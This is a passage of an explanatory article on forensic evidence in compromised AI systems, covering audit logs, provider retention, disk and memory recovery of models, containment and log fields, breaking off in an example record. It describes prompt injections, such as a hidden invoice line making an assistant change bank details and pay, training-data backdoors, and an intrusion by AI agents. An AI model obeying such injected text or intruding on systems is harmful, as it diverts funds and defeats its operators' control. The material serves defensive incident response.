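# Forensic evidence in AI systems: audit logs, classifier logs, model checksums and behavioural baselines

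## What counts as evidence when an AI system is compromised

Digital forensics is the use of scientific methods to find, collect, examine and analyse data while keeping that data unaltered and documenting everyone who handles it. The field developed around break-ins to computers and networks. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) divides an investigation into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-86. AI forensics applies the same phases to systems built around an AI model, most often a language model, which takes in and produces text. In both fields, a forensic artifact is a record or trace that a system leaves as it runs and that an investigator can use to establish what happened.

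Two incidents at an imaginary company illustrate how the artifacts differ. In the first, an attacker installs a malicious program on the company's file server that copies customer records to a machine abroad. In the second, the company's AI assistant, which processes invoices from a shared mailbox, opens an invoice whose notes field contains a sentence instructing the assistant to change the supplier's bank account number and pay at once. The assistant does so, and no employee sees the sentence.

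The invoice scenario follows a hypothetical in a vendor's blog post, Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, but attackers have tried similar things. ThreatLabz, a security research team, found a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. According to Security Affairs' *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, the site contained hidden text, aimed at AI coding assistants, that described a payment as a routine step in getting an API key.

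An investigator would copy the infected server's memory while the machine is still running, copy its disk, and collect the malicious program and the firewall's record of the connection abroad. The program does not belong on the server, and finding it explains much of the incident.

In the invoice case, the assistant's own software changed the account number under its own valid login, so there is no foreign program to find. The permission check passed because the company had authorised the assistant to edit supplier records. The investigator would collect the invoice file exactly as it arrived, the text the software extracted from it, the rest of the model's input, the model's exact reply, the recorded change to the supplier database, and the logs of the mailbox and the payment system. A printout of the invoice would not be enough. SecurityWeek relays an example from the security firm Bowbridge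 in which the hidden instruction was in the metadata of a supplier's quote, which would not appear in a printout.

### What investigators take from an ordinary computer

A disk image is a bit-for-bit copy of a storage device. Unlike a normal backup, it includes the parts of the disk that hold no current file. Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so the contents stay until something overwrites them. Filesystems also allocate space in fixed units, so a 7-kilobyte file in a 32-kilobyte unit leaves 25 kilobytes that may still hold pieces of older files. Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media*, a 2026 course page, gives much the same definition as the NIST guide did twenty years earlier, and adds that the copying must not alter the source.

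A memory image is a copy of what is in RAM, the working memory that is cleared when a computer loses power. It can contain recent commands, open documents and password hashes. Making the copy changes the memory slightly, because the copying program has to load into it.

A malware binary is the attacker's program in executable form. Analysts can examine its code or run it on an isolated machine and observe what it does. They use it to derive indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a file's hash or a server's address, that other organisations can search for on their own systems.

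A checksum, as investigators of AI systems use the word, is a short value, or hash, that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so if the hash of a copy equals the hash of the original, the copy is exact. Kent and colleagues told US agencies to use the SHA-1 function, but that advice is now out of date (their footnote mentions NIST's plan to move to stronger functions by 2010). Course slides from 2026 at samsclass.info list SHA-256 as the preferred function.

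Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. The NIST procedure is to log everyone who had physical custody, record each action and its time, lock the evidence away between uses, and analyse only copies. The same procedure applies to any kind of evidence, including a text file of an AI assistant's conversation as well as a hard drive.

### The parts of an AI system

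A language model computes a continuation of the text it receives, using its weights, the numbers that training produced and that operators store in files. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so differences between replies come from the context (all the text the model received for each reply), the software's settings, and randomness in how the model picks each word.

In the invoice case, the context would begin with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on how to handle invoices. The user's request comes next. The company may also keep contracts and supplier records in a document store, and the software selects passages from it that look relevant and adds them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The invoice comes last. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates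 the operator's instructions from a supplier's notes field. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation by placing text in the model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions.

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a shell, a browser or a payment system, and that is run in a loop by software called the harness. The harness builds the context, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a structured request to update a supplier's account number in a database, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. The model never accesses the database directly. The harness usually also writes the agent audit log, a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and identities, so actions that bypassed the harness will be missing from that log.

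Some harnesses also keep reasoning traces, text in which the model works towards its next step. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, treats these traces as evidence with no analogue in traditional software and as the closest available approximation to an agent's intent. They are only an approximation because a trace is itself model output and may not match what drove the action.

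### Four kinds of compromise and what each leaves behind

The most detailed general guidance on responding to such incidents is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open. It groups incidents by attack route and affected area: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. For collecting evidence, it is more useful to group them by where the attacker's change is, because that largely determines what evidence remains.

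When instructions are injected at run time, as with the invoice, the change is in the context and disappears with it unless somebody stored the context. The source document and the effects remain, and possibly a transcript, the full text of the agent's run. In CoSAI's playbook for this case, the response depends on where the text came from. If it came from a user, responders suspend the session; if it came from a retrieved document, they re-rank, filter or remove the content; if it came from the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline. Sending the trace to the security team comes after these steps, so a responder who follows the playbook exactly could remove the poisoned passage before anyone has copied it.

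Changes to stored state last longer. Agents often keep notes between sessions (their memory) and depend on document indexes and configuration files. An attacker can change all of these, and an investigator can copy them. Bad entries are hard to recognise because a planted memory looks like any other. Under CoSAI's playbook for memory injection, analysts compare suspect entries with earlier, harmless reasoning chains, and the response team receives a snapshot of the memory before anyone deletes anything. Investigating configuration changes is more like ordinary cloud forensics. AWS advises customers to look for modified or missing guardrails, tampering with the AI system's logging, and new or changed agents.

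An attacker can alter a model's weights by swapping the weight file, training the model further, or slipping examples into its training data. Any of these may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A swapped file has a different checksum from the original, which is decisive evidence if the operator recorded the original's checksum. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the first recorded checksum already belongs to the poisoned model, and every later check will pass. The evidence is then in the training data and the records of the training run, which may be old. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a legal article on incident response, puts the gap between poisoning and discovery at weeks or months.

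The remaining kind of compromise is an ordinary intrusion into the machines that run the model, as happened at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, where the intruders were AI agents. Such an intrusion leaves login records, processes, network connections and files, and the NIST procedures apply with little change. The AI-specific question is what the intruder could reach from those machines, such as weights to steal, stored prompts to read or audit logs to edit.

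Real incidents mix these categories. An attacker can inject an instruction for an agent to write something to its memory, and an intruder on a server can replace a weight file. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns responders that an AI incident that looks like ordinary malware or a hijacked account may have started with a prompt injection. Model extraction, in which someone copies a model's behaviour by sending it large numbers of queries, fits none of the four categories because the attacker uses the system as designed and changes nothing in it. Query records are almost the only evidence of this kind of attack.

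### Traditional artifacts and their nearest AI counterparts

Investigators trained on computers tend to look for equivalents, and there are some. All of them break down somewhere.

| Traditional artifact | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disk image | A copy of the weights, system prompt, configuration, agent memory and document index at one moment | Different companies often hold the parts, and the copy may lack the context behind any particular reply |
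| Process memory image | The context of one reply | RAM holds data whether or not anyone planned to record it; a past context survives reliably only if someone stored it |
| Malware binary | The injected text | A binary usually behaves the same way on any compatible machine; injected text works on some models, in some contexts, some of the time |
| Indicator of compromise | A distinctive phrase, or the source of the text | An attacker can reword a sentence, which changes its hash and keeps its meaning |
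| System and command logs | Agent audit log | The harness writes the log, and its designers chose how much detail to keep |
| Antivirus or intrusion alert | Classification event log, the record of what an automatic classifier decided about each input or output | A score means little without the threshold and the classifier version |
| File-integrity database | Checksums of the weight files | A match does not rule out poisoning before the first checksum, or a changed system prompt |
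| User-behaviour profile | Behavioural baseline, stored measurements of how the system answered a fixed set of inputs while people trusted it | Answers vary from run to run, and a backdoor stays hidden if its trigger is not among the inputs |

The mismatch between memory and context causes the most trouble in practice. For example, in TechInformed's account of Microsoft's playbook for its Copilot assistant, the audit log gives investigators the user's identity, the time, the resources accessed and some safety metadata, but Microsoft states that the log does not store the full text of prompts and responses. Investigators must therefore look elsewhere for the text that steered the assistant.

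Investigators cannot treat injected text like a malware sample, mainly because replaying it may not reproduce the incident. Microsoft describes the traditional method as tracing a known code path, where the same input gives the same bad result and a fix proves that the result will not recur. A model may respond differently to the same prompt on another run. If an investigator gives the assistant the invoice again and it pays the right account, that single run does not show that the invoice was harmless. Ten runs with two wrong payments would be much better evidence, provided that the model, the settings and the rest of the context match those of the original incident.

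File-integrity checking works fairly well on AI models. Kent and colleagues describe tools that hash operating-system files and compare the results with databases of known values, and model weights can be hashed in the same way. Such databases are practical for operating systems because the same files are found on many machines. A company that retrains its own model may hold the only copy, so a checksum from before the incident exists only if the company saved one.

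A behavioural baseline built from a fixed test set has an advantage over a traditional user profile, because an investigator can run the same tests on a model repeatedly. An investigator who suspects that someone else is using an employee's account has only the existing login and activity records, and cannot rerun the employee's week. A model's answers vary, however, so Microsoft wants sustained testing under varied conditions after a fix, not just a single pass. Andrea Fortuna's *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a practitioner's essay, uses "baseline" for an agent's normal pattern of tool use, retrieval and working hours, which is closer to a user profile. Both kinds of baseline are useful, but only the fixed test set lets an investigator put the same questions to the system before and after a suspected compromise.

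### Do AI incidents leave malware or memory dumps?

Writers on AI incidents often claim that the old evidence is gone. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, traditional response plans assume that evidence will be in familiar places, such as system logs and disk images, and this isn't true of AI systems. In a reading list, the practitioner kkmookhey calls the artifacts novel and contrasts system prompts and tool traces with the packet captures and filesystem images of older tools. Legal 500 makes the strongest claim, that system logs and file-integrity checks are "not much help" when the compromise of a language model generates no reliable forensic records.

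A pure prompt injection attack leaves no malicious program on disk, because the attacker sends only words and the harness runs its normal code. TechInformed reports Microsoft's view that prompt abuse can leave no obvious trace, since it works through natural language. If the model runs at an outside provider, the customer cannot image the provider's memory either, but the customer's own machines may still hold evidence. An episode of TLP - The Digital Forensics Podcast lists prompts and AI responses among the things investigators have recovered from RAM dumps of computers that nobody had restarted. A podcast is weak support, and this one doesn't indicate how often such recovery works, but it is consistent with what the NIST guide says about memory in general.

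The claim is wrong outside pure prompt injection. Some model files can carry malware that runs when a program loads them. Investigators can take disk and memory images of a compromised host as they would of any other, and researchers have recovered working models from memory images. Even the invoice is a file on a mail server, with a hash and an arrival time. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, explains that AI systems are computer programs and leave artifacts in the same places as other programs.

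Legal 500's version is also conditional. It says logs are no help *when no reliable records are generated*, and the operator decides whether a system generates records. The article also argues that the evidence is probabilistic, because a tampered model leaves no clean log entry and its outputs only shift in ways that resemble normal drift. That is fair for a model poisoned in training, and for any model without a trusted reference copy. It does not hold for a swapped weight file with a checksum on record, because the checksum mismatch is deterministic.

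### CoSAI's approach to AI forensics

Most of CoSAI's forensic guidance concerns preparation, because evidence of a prompt injection exists only if someone arranged to keep it. Investigators should be able to get from an AI system the system prompt, the user prompts, the other request parameters and the response. CoSAI insists on the raw output because the model will generally not produce the same output again from the same input. The system should also log every call to an outside function, including calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

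The framework's list of log fields includes the time, the identity of the person or machine that acted, the prompt and reply, the model's name and version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls, and a session identifier that links records from different services. Someone could use these fields to reconstruct the invoice payment step by step. Other fields on the list, such as response time, token counts and a confidence score, are more useful for detecting a possible problem than for explaining it.

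Investigators then check whether anything bypassed the guardrails, whether the attacker modified a prompt, whether the system produced harmful content or sensitive information that an attacker could take, and whether there was any other manipulation of the data or system. CoSAI also recommends checking web server logs and database query logs, which are useful because they do not depend on the harness. It also recommends that operators track whether user inputs end up in training data. Without this tracking, a later model could be trained on text from an incident and nobody would be able to show how that happened.

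Attackers have long been able to target forensic tools, and AI tools carry a similar risk. An investigator who uses one to summarise a transcript is giving it the same text that manipulated the compromised model. CoSAI recommends running such tools in an isolated environment.

The framework's guidance is weakest on containment, because its measures for a model with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, the two places where the evidence is most likely to be. The guidance calls for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model weights and the state of the vector database (the searchable index behind retrieval), but it gives no method there for copying or hashing them. A team in a hurry may well start containment before making the copies.

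CoSAI acknowledges that it describes what an investigator would want if storage and money were unlimited, and it tells operators to set their retention goals when they design the system. Microsoft points to another conflict to resolve early, between logging defaults designed to protect privacy and what investigators need.

Investigators may be unable to obtain good records even when they exist. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the type of system determines which artifacts exist, while access determines which of them an investigator can use. An investigator with full access can hash the weights and read the internal logs. One who can only send prompts and read replies has only the model's behaviour as evidence. In the invoice case, the company has the invoice, the mailbox logs and the payment record. If it rents the model, the vendor has the weights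 and perhaps the only stored copy of the context, and according to Legal 500, the contract may not cover forensic cooperation.

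## Securing the evidence before it disappears

Investigators copy evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), usually called RFC 3227, gives an example order for a typical computer: the processor's registers and cache; memory and the tables of running processes and network routes; temporary files; the disk; remote logs; the layout of the machine and network; and archival media.

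An AI system needs a different list, partly because other companies hold some of the items. For the invoice assistant it would look roughly like this:

| Evidence | Where it is | Who controls it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live context and process memory | Main memory of the machine running the harness; main and graphics memory of the machine running the model | The company for its own machines, the provider for a rented model | Until the process ends or the power goes off, and often less |
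| Local agent files | Disk of the machine running the harness | The company, or the employee whose account runs the agent | From a day for some logs to indefinitely for transcripts |
| Document index and agent memory | Databases and text files, sometimes at a separate cloud service | The company or the index vendor | Until the next re-indexing or the agent's next note |
| Configuration and system prompts | Settings files, a code repository or a provider's web console | The company's developers | Until the next edit, unless backups hold older versions |
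| Provider records | The provider's servers, or the customer's own cloud storage | The provider or the customer | A fixed period, often about a month; nothing if logging was off |
| Weights | Model files on disk, or the provider's servers | Whoever runs the model | Usually until someone replaces the file |

By the time an employee notices the wrong payment, the assistant may have processed twenty more invoices, each with its own context. The context that contained the malicious sentence may remain only as leftover text in memory.

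A model provider deletes records on a schedule, so the request to preserve them should go out on the first day, even if the records take weeks to arrive. This departs from Brezinski and Killalea's order, which puts remote logs after the disk and makes sense when the remote machine is the company's own log server. One person can write to the provider while another copies the machine. Brezinski and Killalea recommend dividing the work this way when several devices need attention, and going step by step on each device.

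Investigators usually secure model weights last because the files are large and rarely change. Some models keep training after deployment, though, and their weights can change within minutes.

Several older rules apply unchanged. Investigators should leave the machine running until they have finished collecting, run their own copying tools from protected media, and note how far each clock is from standard time. The clock check is easy to skip, but skipping it causes trouble later, when someone has to match events in the mailbox, the agent's transcript and the payment system to the second.

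Brezinski and Killalea also say to collect first and analyse later. If an AI assistant has paid the wrong account, investigators should copy the evidence before asking it why, and should then put the question to a copy of the system. Questioning the original starts a new run, which adds to the transcript and may lead the assistant to rewrite its own notes. The answer would also be weak evidence, since the model would produce a plausible explanation from whatever is now in its context.

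### What agents and local models leave on disk

Two 2026 studies mapped the files that AI software leaves on an ordinary computer. Both used differential analysis, which involves copying the disk, performing one action, copying the disk again and listing what changed.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* applied it to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people install on their own machines and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw can run commands, send email and control a browser. The researchers ran a February 2026 version on a virtual Linux machine. They first read the source code to learn where the program might store data, then compared disk images from before and after each action to look for files the program had created, deleted, renamed or altered.

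*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) studied local model runners, which run a downloaded language model on the user's own computer with no provider involved. Murtuza tested August 2025 versions of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, each on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux. In each of the six setups, he entered ten prompts, some with made-up keywords that would be easy to find, then shut the machine down normally and searched the disk image for the prompts.

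The main locations are below, with `~` standing for the user's home folder.

| Program | Location | Contents | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | `~/.openclaw/agents/AGENT-ID/sessions/` | Transcripts with messages, tool calls and results | The full context of each model call is missing |
| OpenClaw | `/tmp/openclaw/` | Runtime logs | The program deletes logs older than 24 hours |
| OpenClaw | `~/.openclaw/workspace/` and `~/.openclaw/memory/` | Standing instructions, memory notes and their search index | Both the agent and the user can edit the notes |
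| OpenClaw | `~/.openclaw/openclaw.json` and its `.bak` copies | Current and earlier settings | May include live credentials |
| Ollama | `~/.ollama/history` | Prompts typed at the command line | No replies, and no requests from other programs |
| Ollama | `~/.ollama/logs/server.log` | Server activity, possibly full text in debug mode | The user can redirect or delete it |
| LM Studio | `~/.lmstudio/conversations/` | Complete chats with times and model names | Only chats held in the program's own window |
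| LM Studio | `~/.lmstudio/.internal/api-prediction-history/` | Requests, including those from other programs | Binary files that need decoding |
| llama.cpp | The shell's history file, such as `~/.bash_history` | The launch command, sometimes with the prompt | Nothing that the user typed in interactive mode |

OpenClaw's transcripts are the best single source of evidence, and their text remains after a user deletes a session. The program only takes the session off the session list and renames the transcript file by adding "deleted" and the time. OpenClaw stores files that a user sent to the agent, such as images and voice notes, in a separate media folder, and the transcript includes their paths.

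OpenClaw does not save the complete context it assembles for each call to the model, which makes prompt injections harder to investigate. An investigator can see from the transcript that a user asked for something and that the agent then ran a command, but may be unable to establish which memory notes and standing instructions were in the model's context at the time.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* describes ways to recover part of it. If the agent read or edited one of its own notes, the transcript has the text it read or wrote, which shows what the file contained at that time. Edits that a person (or an intruder) made outside the agent don't appear there. The backup copies of the settings are dated, so the last one from before the incident shows roughly what the settings were. The runtime logs are often the best source for the list of tools offered to the model,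 but they don't name the session, so the investigator has to match them to it by time.

The program deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up and again when someone changes the logging settings. An administrator who restarts a misbehaving agent, or turns on more detailed logging to catch the next attack, therefore triggers the deletion. Many Linux systems also clear the `/tmp` folder when they restart. A second short-lived file lists the subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for smaller tasks. By default, the program removes each entry about an hour after creating it, although the subagents' own transcripts often remain.

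Investigators should copy the whole `.openclaw` folder, even when they think they know which file matters. When researchers repeated the same reminder request under the same conditions, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks. Settings files and folder layout stayed the same from run to run, but anything that depended on the model's choices varied. The copy will contain passwords and access keys, including the Telegram token in the plain-text settings, so it needs restricted access and the company should replace those keys.

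Some agent software leaves far less evidence. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* compares OpenClaw with AutoGen, a Microsoft agent-building framework that Walker and colleagues had examined earlier. AutoGen kept its conversations only in memory, and its developers had deprecated runtime logging. Walker's team found fragments of model replies in memory images after some tasks but not others.

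The local model runners differ just as much. In LM Studio, Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their replies on both operating systems. Ollama's history file had all the prompts typed at the command line but none of the replies. With llama.cpp, prompts included in the launch command were in the shell's history, but prompts typed in interactive mode were nowhere on the disk.

Recovering all ten prompts from a freshly used machine shows which programs write prompts to disk, but it is weak evidence of what survives after months of use or a deliberate clean-up. The figures also mostly cover prompts typed by a person. A harness normally reaches a local model through its API, the interface for other programs, and Ollama's history file omits those requests. If the invoice assistant ran on Ollama, the file would probably be empty or full of some developer's experiments, and the harness's own transcript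 would matter much more. LM Studio leaves better evidence because it keeps a separate history of API requests.

LM Studio also caches the text it extracts from uploaded documents. This cache could preserve the exact text the model received from a malicious file, even after someone has deleted the original. Murtuza's text and summary tables give different locations for the cache, which is another reason to copy the program's whole folder.

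Neither study establishes how long these traces last. The OpenClaw study did not test durability over long periods, covered only one operating system, and excluded memory and network traffic. Both OpenClaw and the runners change quickly, so an investigator should record the installed version and check that the paths match it. The OpenClaw researchers released a tool that extracts and links the files automatically, which is useful as long as the format doesn't change.

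### When a provider runs the model

A company that rents its model from a provider may still have the harness's transcript on its own machines. The provider's settings determine whether anyone has a second, independent copy of the prompts and replies, and the settings that keep one are often off by default.

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, can save full requests and replies to the customer's own cloud storage. This feature, model invocation logging, is off by default, and turning it on after an incident does not recover earlier exchanges. The customer decides how long to keep the files. A separate service, CloudTrail, records who called which model and when, but not the text. Its standard event history goes back 90 days. In the invoice case, CloudTrail could confirm that the assistant called the model at 10:42 but could not show the sentence that redirected the payment.

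Similarly, Google Cloud in 2025 always logged administrative changes and kept those logs for 400 days, but customers had to switch on most logs of data access. They also had to configure the Vertex AI service to save a model's prompts and replies.

OpenAI's audit log for business customers is of limited use for this purpose. It covers administrative events, such as logins and the creation of access keys, and an administrator has to activate it. The text of API requests goes into abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI kept for up to 30 days by default in 2025. Those logs exist for OpenAI's own checks and customers cannot search them, so a company has to ask OpenAI for the records. Anthropic likewise deleted ordinary API traffic within 30 days, but it kept text for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged it as violating Anthropic's rules.

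Microsoft's Copilot audit log omits the text of conversations, but that text may still exist in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Microsoft's legal search tools can find it there unless the customer's own deletion rules have removed it. The audit log's standard retention period was 180 days in 2025, so a company that investigates in month seven may have conversations with no matching audit entries, or audit entries whose conversations have been deleted.

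Some customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after returning the answer. This protects medical or legal data, for example, but it means the provider cannot help much after an attack. The provider still has billing records and request counts. Anthropic also kept the results of its safety classifiers under such contracts, and the terms may not cover features that store files or conversations. For everything else, the customer's own logs are the only copy.

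Providers revise these terms often, so an investigator should read the current ones and save a dated copy with the evidence. The preservation request should include the account, the model's exact name, the time window and any request identifiers in the harness's log. Without the identifiers, a provider that handles millions of requests an hour may have trouble finding the right one. A law, court order or contract may require the provider to keep records longer than usual, but the company shouldn't count on that.

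### Copying the memory of a model server

If the company runs the model itself, memory can contain evidence that is missing from the disk. While the model runs, main memory contains the prompt and the reply as readable text. The weights are often in the separate memory of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic.

Copying main memory is routine. Murtuza did it during the chats, using LiME on Linux and WinPmem on Windows. He thinks that prompts typed into llama.cpp's interactive mode may be recoverable only from such a copy or from the swap file, where the operating system moves data when memory runs short. His recovery percentages cover only the disk, so no measured success rate supports this view. An investigator would search the copy for a distinctive phrase, such as the supplier's name or the new account number.

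Recovering a whole model is much harder, because the weights in graphics memory are long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, found a way to do it by using the two memories together. Their program, AiP, works roughly as follows:

1. It takes an image of main memory and an image of graphics memory, the second made immediately after the first.
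2. In main memory it finds the software object that represents the model, and from there the description of every layer, including the shape of its arrays of weights.
3. It follows the addresses in those descriptions to the numbers themselves, in either memory, and discards leftover arrays that no longer belong to the model.
4. It builds an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's machine and fills in the recovered weights.

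The team tested five model designs on three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular machine-learning frameworks. AiP recovered all 30 models, and each scored exactly the same on test data as the original. Recovery took from a little over a minute to almost six hours. These were small models for classifying images and film reviews. The largest had about 94 million weights, whereas widely used language models have billions.

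In one experiment, the researchers trained two image models continuously, copied memory every five minutes, and partway through began adding poisoned images to the training data. In the last snapshot before the poisoning, the backdoor almost never worked. Five minutes later it worked about 98 per cent of the time in one model and every time in the other, and it remained after the training data was clean again. When a system trains continuously like this, a weight file saved earlier the same day could predate the backdoor and so contain no trace of it.

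In a February 2026 follow-up, *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues point out that weights alone are often useless because companies customise the code that runs them. Their program, ZEN, recovers the model's code from memory as well as its weights. It identifies the public model the company started from, works out the differences and applies them to a fresh copy. ZEN got all 21 test models running again, including Meta's language models Llama 2 and Llama 3, which have 6.7 and 8.0 billion weights. When the researchers instead exported the recovered weights in a common exchange format, without the custom code, only one of the 14 customised models ran.

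The evidence for the language models is somewhat weaker than for the other models. Oygenblik and colleagues did not have the Llama training data, so they ran 100 text samples and read the output to judge whether it made sense. For the image models, they compared accuracy before and after recovery, and the figures matched.

Most investigations won't need a memory image. If the model does not learn after deployment and its weight file is on the disk, copying and hashing the file is quicker. A memory image is worth the effort when the file is encrypted, the model keeps training, or someone may have altered the model after the server loaded it, because the image can show which model was actually running.

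Recovering a model from memory will fail on some systems. AiP needs a complete memory image, which secure enclaves (protected areas of memory that other software cannot read) may prevent. ZEN assumes that the hardware does not encrypt memory, and it works only on systems written in Python. The runner that leaves the least on disk, llama.cpp, is written in C++, so ZEN has not been shown to recover a model from it. Searching llama.cpp's memory for prompt text is still possible and much simpler.

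### Stopping the attack without erasing it

In 2002 Brezinski and Killalea observed that reinstalling a computer had become quick enough to be the "easy option", while archiving the evidence was still laborious. AI systems have several similar easy options. Most are sensible repairs, but each removes evidence that an investigator needs.

Resetting an agent's memory removes a planted instruction, but it also destroys the evidence of how the instruction was worded and where it sat among the other notes. OpenClaw names its daily note files by date, so a planted line in one could help establish when the agent stored it. A team can preserve this evidence by copying the memory folder before starting the agent with an empty one.

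Rolling back a model usually means putting the previous version into service, and many deployment tools then delete the version they replaced. If an attacker tampered with that version, the deletion removes the weights that would prove it. Keeping the suspect files under another name requires only storage space. If the model is rented, the team should record its exact version identifier before switching, because the provider may later retire that version, after which nobody can test it.

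Re-indexing can destroy evidence in a less obvious way. When a poisoned document gets into a company's search index, the team will naturally want to delete the document and rebuild the index from what is left. But the old index may contain the text as the software extracted it, which can include things a person wouldn't see on opening the file, such as a hidden sentence in an invoice. To preserve that text, the team can build the new index beside the old one and disconnect the old one from the assistant.

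Sometimes the assistant has to be stopped before anyone can take a memory image, for example if it is paying invoices at that moment. The least destructive way is to block its login at the payment system and the mailbox, and leave its own machine alone. This agrees with Brezinski and Killalea, who tell administrators to remove external avenues for change before collecting evidence. They also warn that disconnecting a machine from the network can set off a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it loses its connection.

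An agent that has lost its logins will keep running, and it may change the files by retrying, writing error messages and carrying out scheduled tasks. If it runs on a virtual machine, the team can suspend the machine, which freezes main memory and disk together. Suspension may not capture graphics memory, so a team that needs the model stored there should copy it first.

Preserving most of the evidence also delays containment very little, because an agent's transcripts, notes and settings are text files that take minutes to copy. Memory images and weights take longer. A company that can't accept an hour's delay over a small misdirected payment can reasonably skip those two if nothing suggests an intruder or a changed model, and still keep the invoice, the transcript and the settings. Brezinski and Killalea did not expect administrators to follow the full procedure in every incident either.

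### A checklist for the first hours

One person should keep timestamped notes throughout. If the agent is still doing harm, someone else should block its outside logins. The preservation request in step 6 can go out as soon as a second person is free.

1. Copy the main memory of the running machine, and the graphics memory straight after it if the model runs there. Don't restart the agent, change its logging settings or ask it questions.
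2. Snapshot the disk. If that is impossible, copy the agent's whole folder, its temporary logs and the shell history.
3. Compute a SHA-256 hash of every copy, store the hashes somewhere else, and do all analysis on a second copy.
4. Export the document index and the agent's memory, and save the suspect document in its original format.
5. Save the settings, system prompt, tool list, software versions and exact model name.
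6. Ask the provider in writing to preserve its records, and download every log that the company's own account can reach.
7. Copy and hash the weights if the company holds them.
8. Check that the copies open and the hashes match. Then reset, roll back, re-index or restart, and write down who did what and when.

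## Reconstructing what an agent did from its audit logs

Once the copies are safe, investigators use the agent audit log to work out what the agent did. How much they can reconstruct depends largely on which fields the operator chose to record.

### What a usable log record contains

The closest thing to a common format is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record their operations. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. All the spans of one task share a trace identifier, and each span also records the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.

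The table below lists the fields an investigator would want. The names beginning with `gen_ai` come from *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's register of field names, and `identity` comes from CoSAI's list.

| What to record | Field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the span | Ordering events and matching them with other systems |
| Person or account | `identity` | Finding whose permissions the agent used |
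| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Telling agents and software releases apart |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Finding the exact model to test later |
| Full input | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Searching for injected text |
| Full output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Seeing which actions the model asked for |
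| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Seeing exactly what the harness executed |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Seeing what came back and entered the context |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Finding a poisoned document |
| Links | Trace, span and parent identifiers, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Joining records from different programs |

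A company can follow the conventions exactly and still have very little evidence to investigate, because the conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Tool arguments and results are optional too. In the invoice case, the default log would include the call to a tool named `update_supplier` but not the new account number.

OpenTelemetry has sensible reasons for this. The text is bulky and often private, and the people who monitor a system's speed shouldn't necessarily be able to read customers' messages. It recommends that production systems store the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it in the span. Investigators then have to copy that store too. As of April 2026, the conventions had no common format for these references, so someone who knows the system may have to explain how to follow them.

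Even when text logging is switched on, some of the text can be missing. The logging software may shorten long messages and so lose a malicious sentence at the end of a long invoice. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save space. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but it may not include the single wrong payment.

The entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. If someone edits the document after the incident, the identifier leads to the new text. A hash of the retrieved passage would reveal the edit, and a copy would be even better.

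The two model fields can differ. A program may request `gpt-4` and get a reply from `gpt-4-0613`. An investigator needs the more specific name to repeat the test.

Operators need to take extra steps to record whose permissions an agent used, because the `gen_ai` fields identify the agent but not the person or account. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine notes that attribution becomes difficult when agents share a service account or borrow a user's login token. The article also recommends recording why each action was allowed, including the decision, the policy version, the inputs to the decision and any human approval. Separate policy software, not the model, should make and record that decision. In the invoice case, this record would show whether the rules let the assistant change bank details without a second person's approval.

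The field names are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Programs that already used an older version are supposed to keep using it unless someone changes the setting. One program may therefore record the provider's name as `gen_ai.system` and another as `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for only one will miss the other program's records.

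### An example record

This is how the tool call that changed the supplier's account might look, with made-up values:

```json
{
  "start_time": "2026-09-14T10:42:07.318Z",
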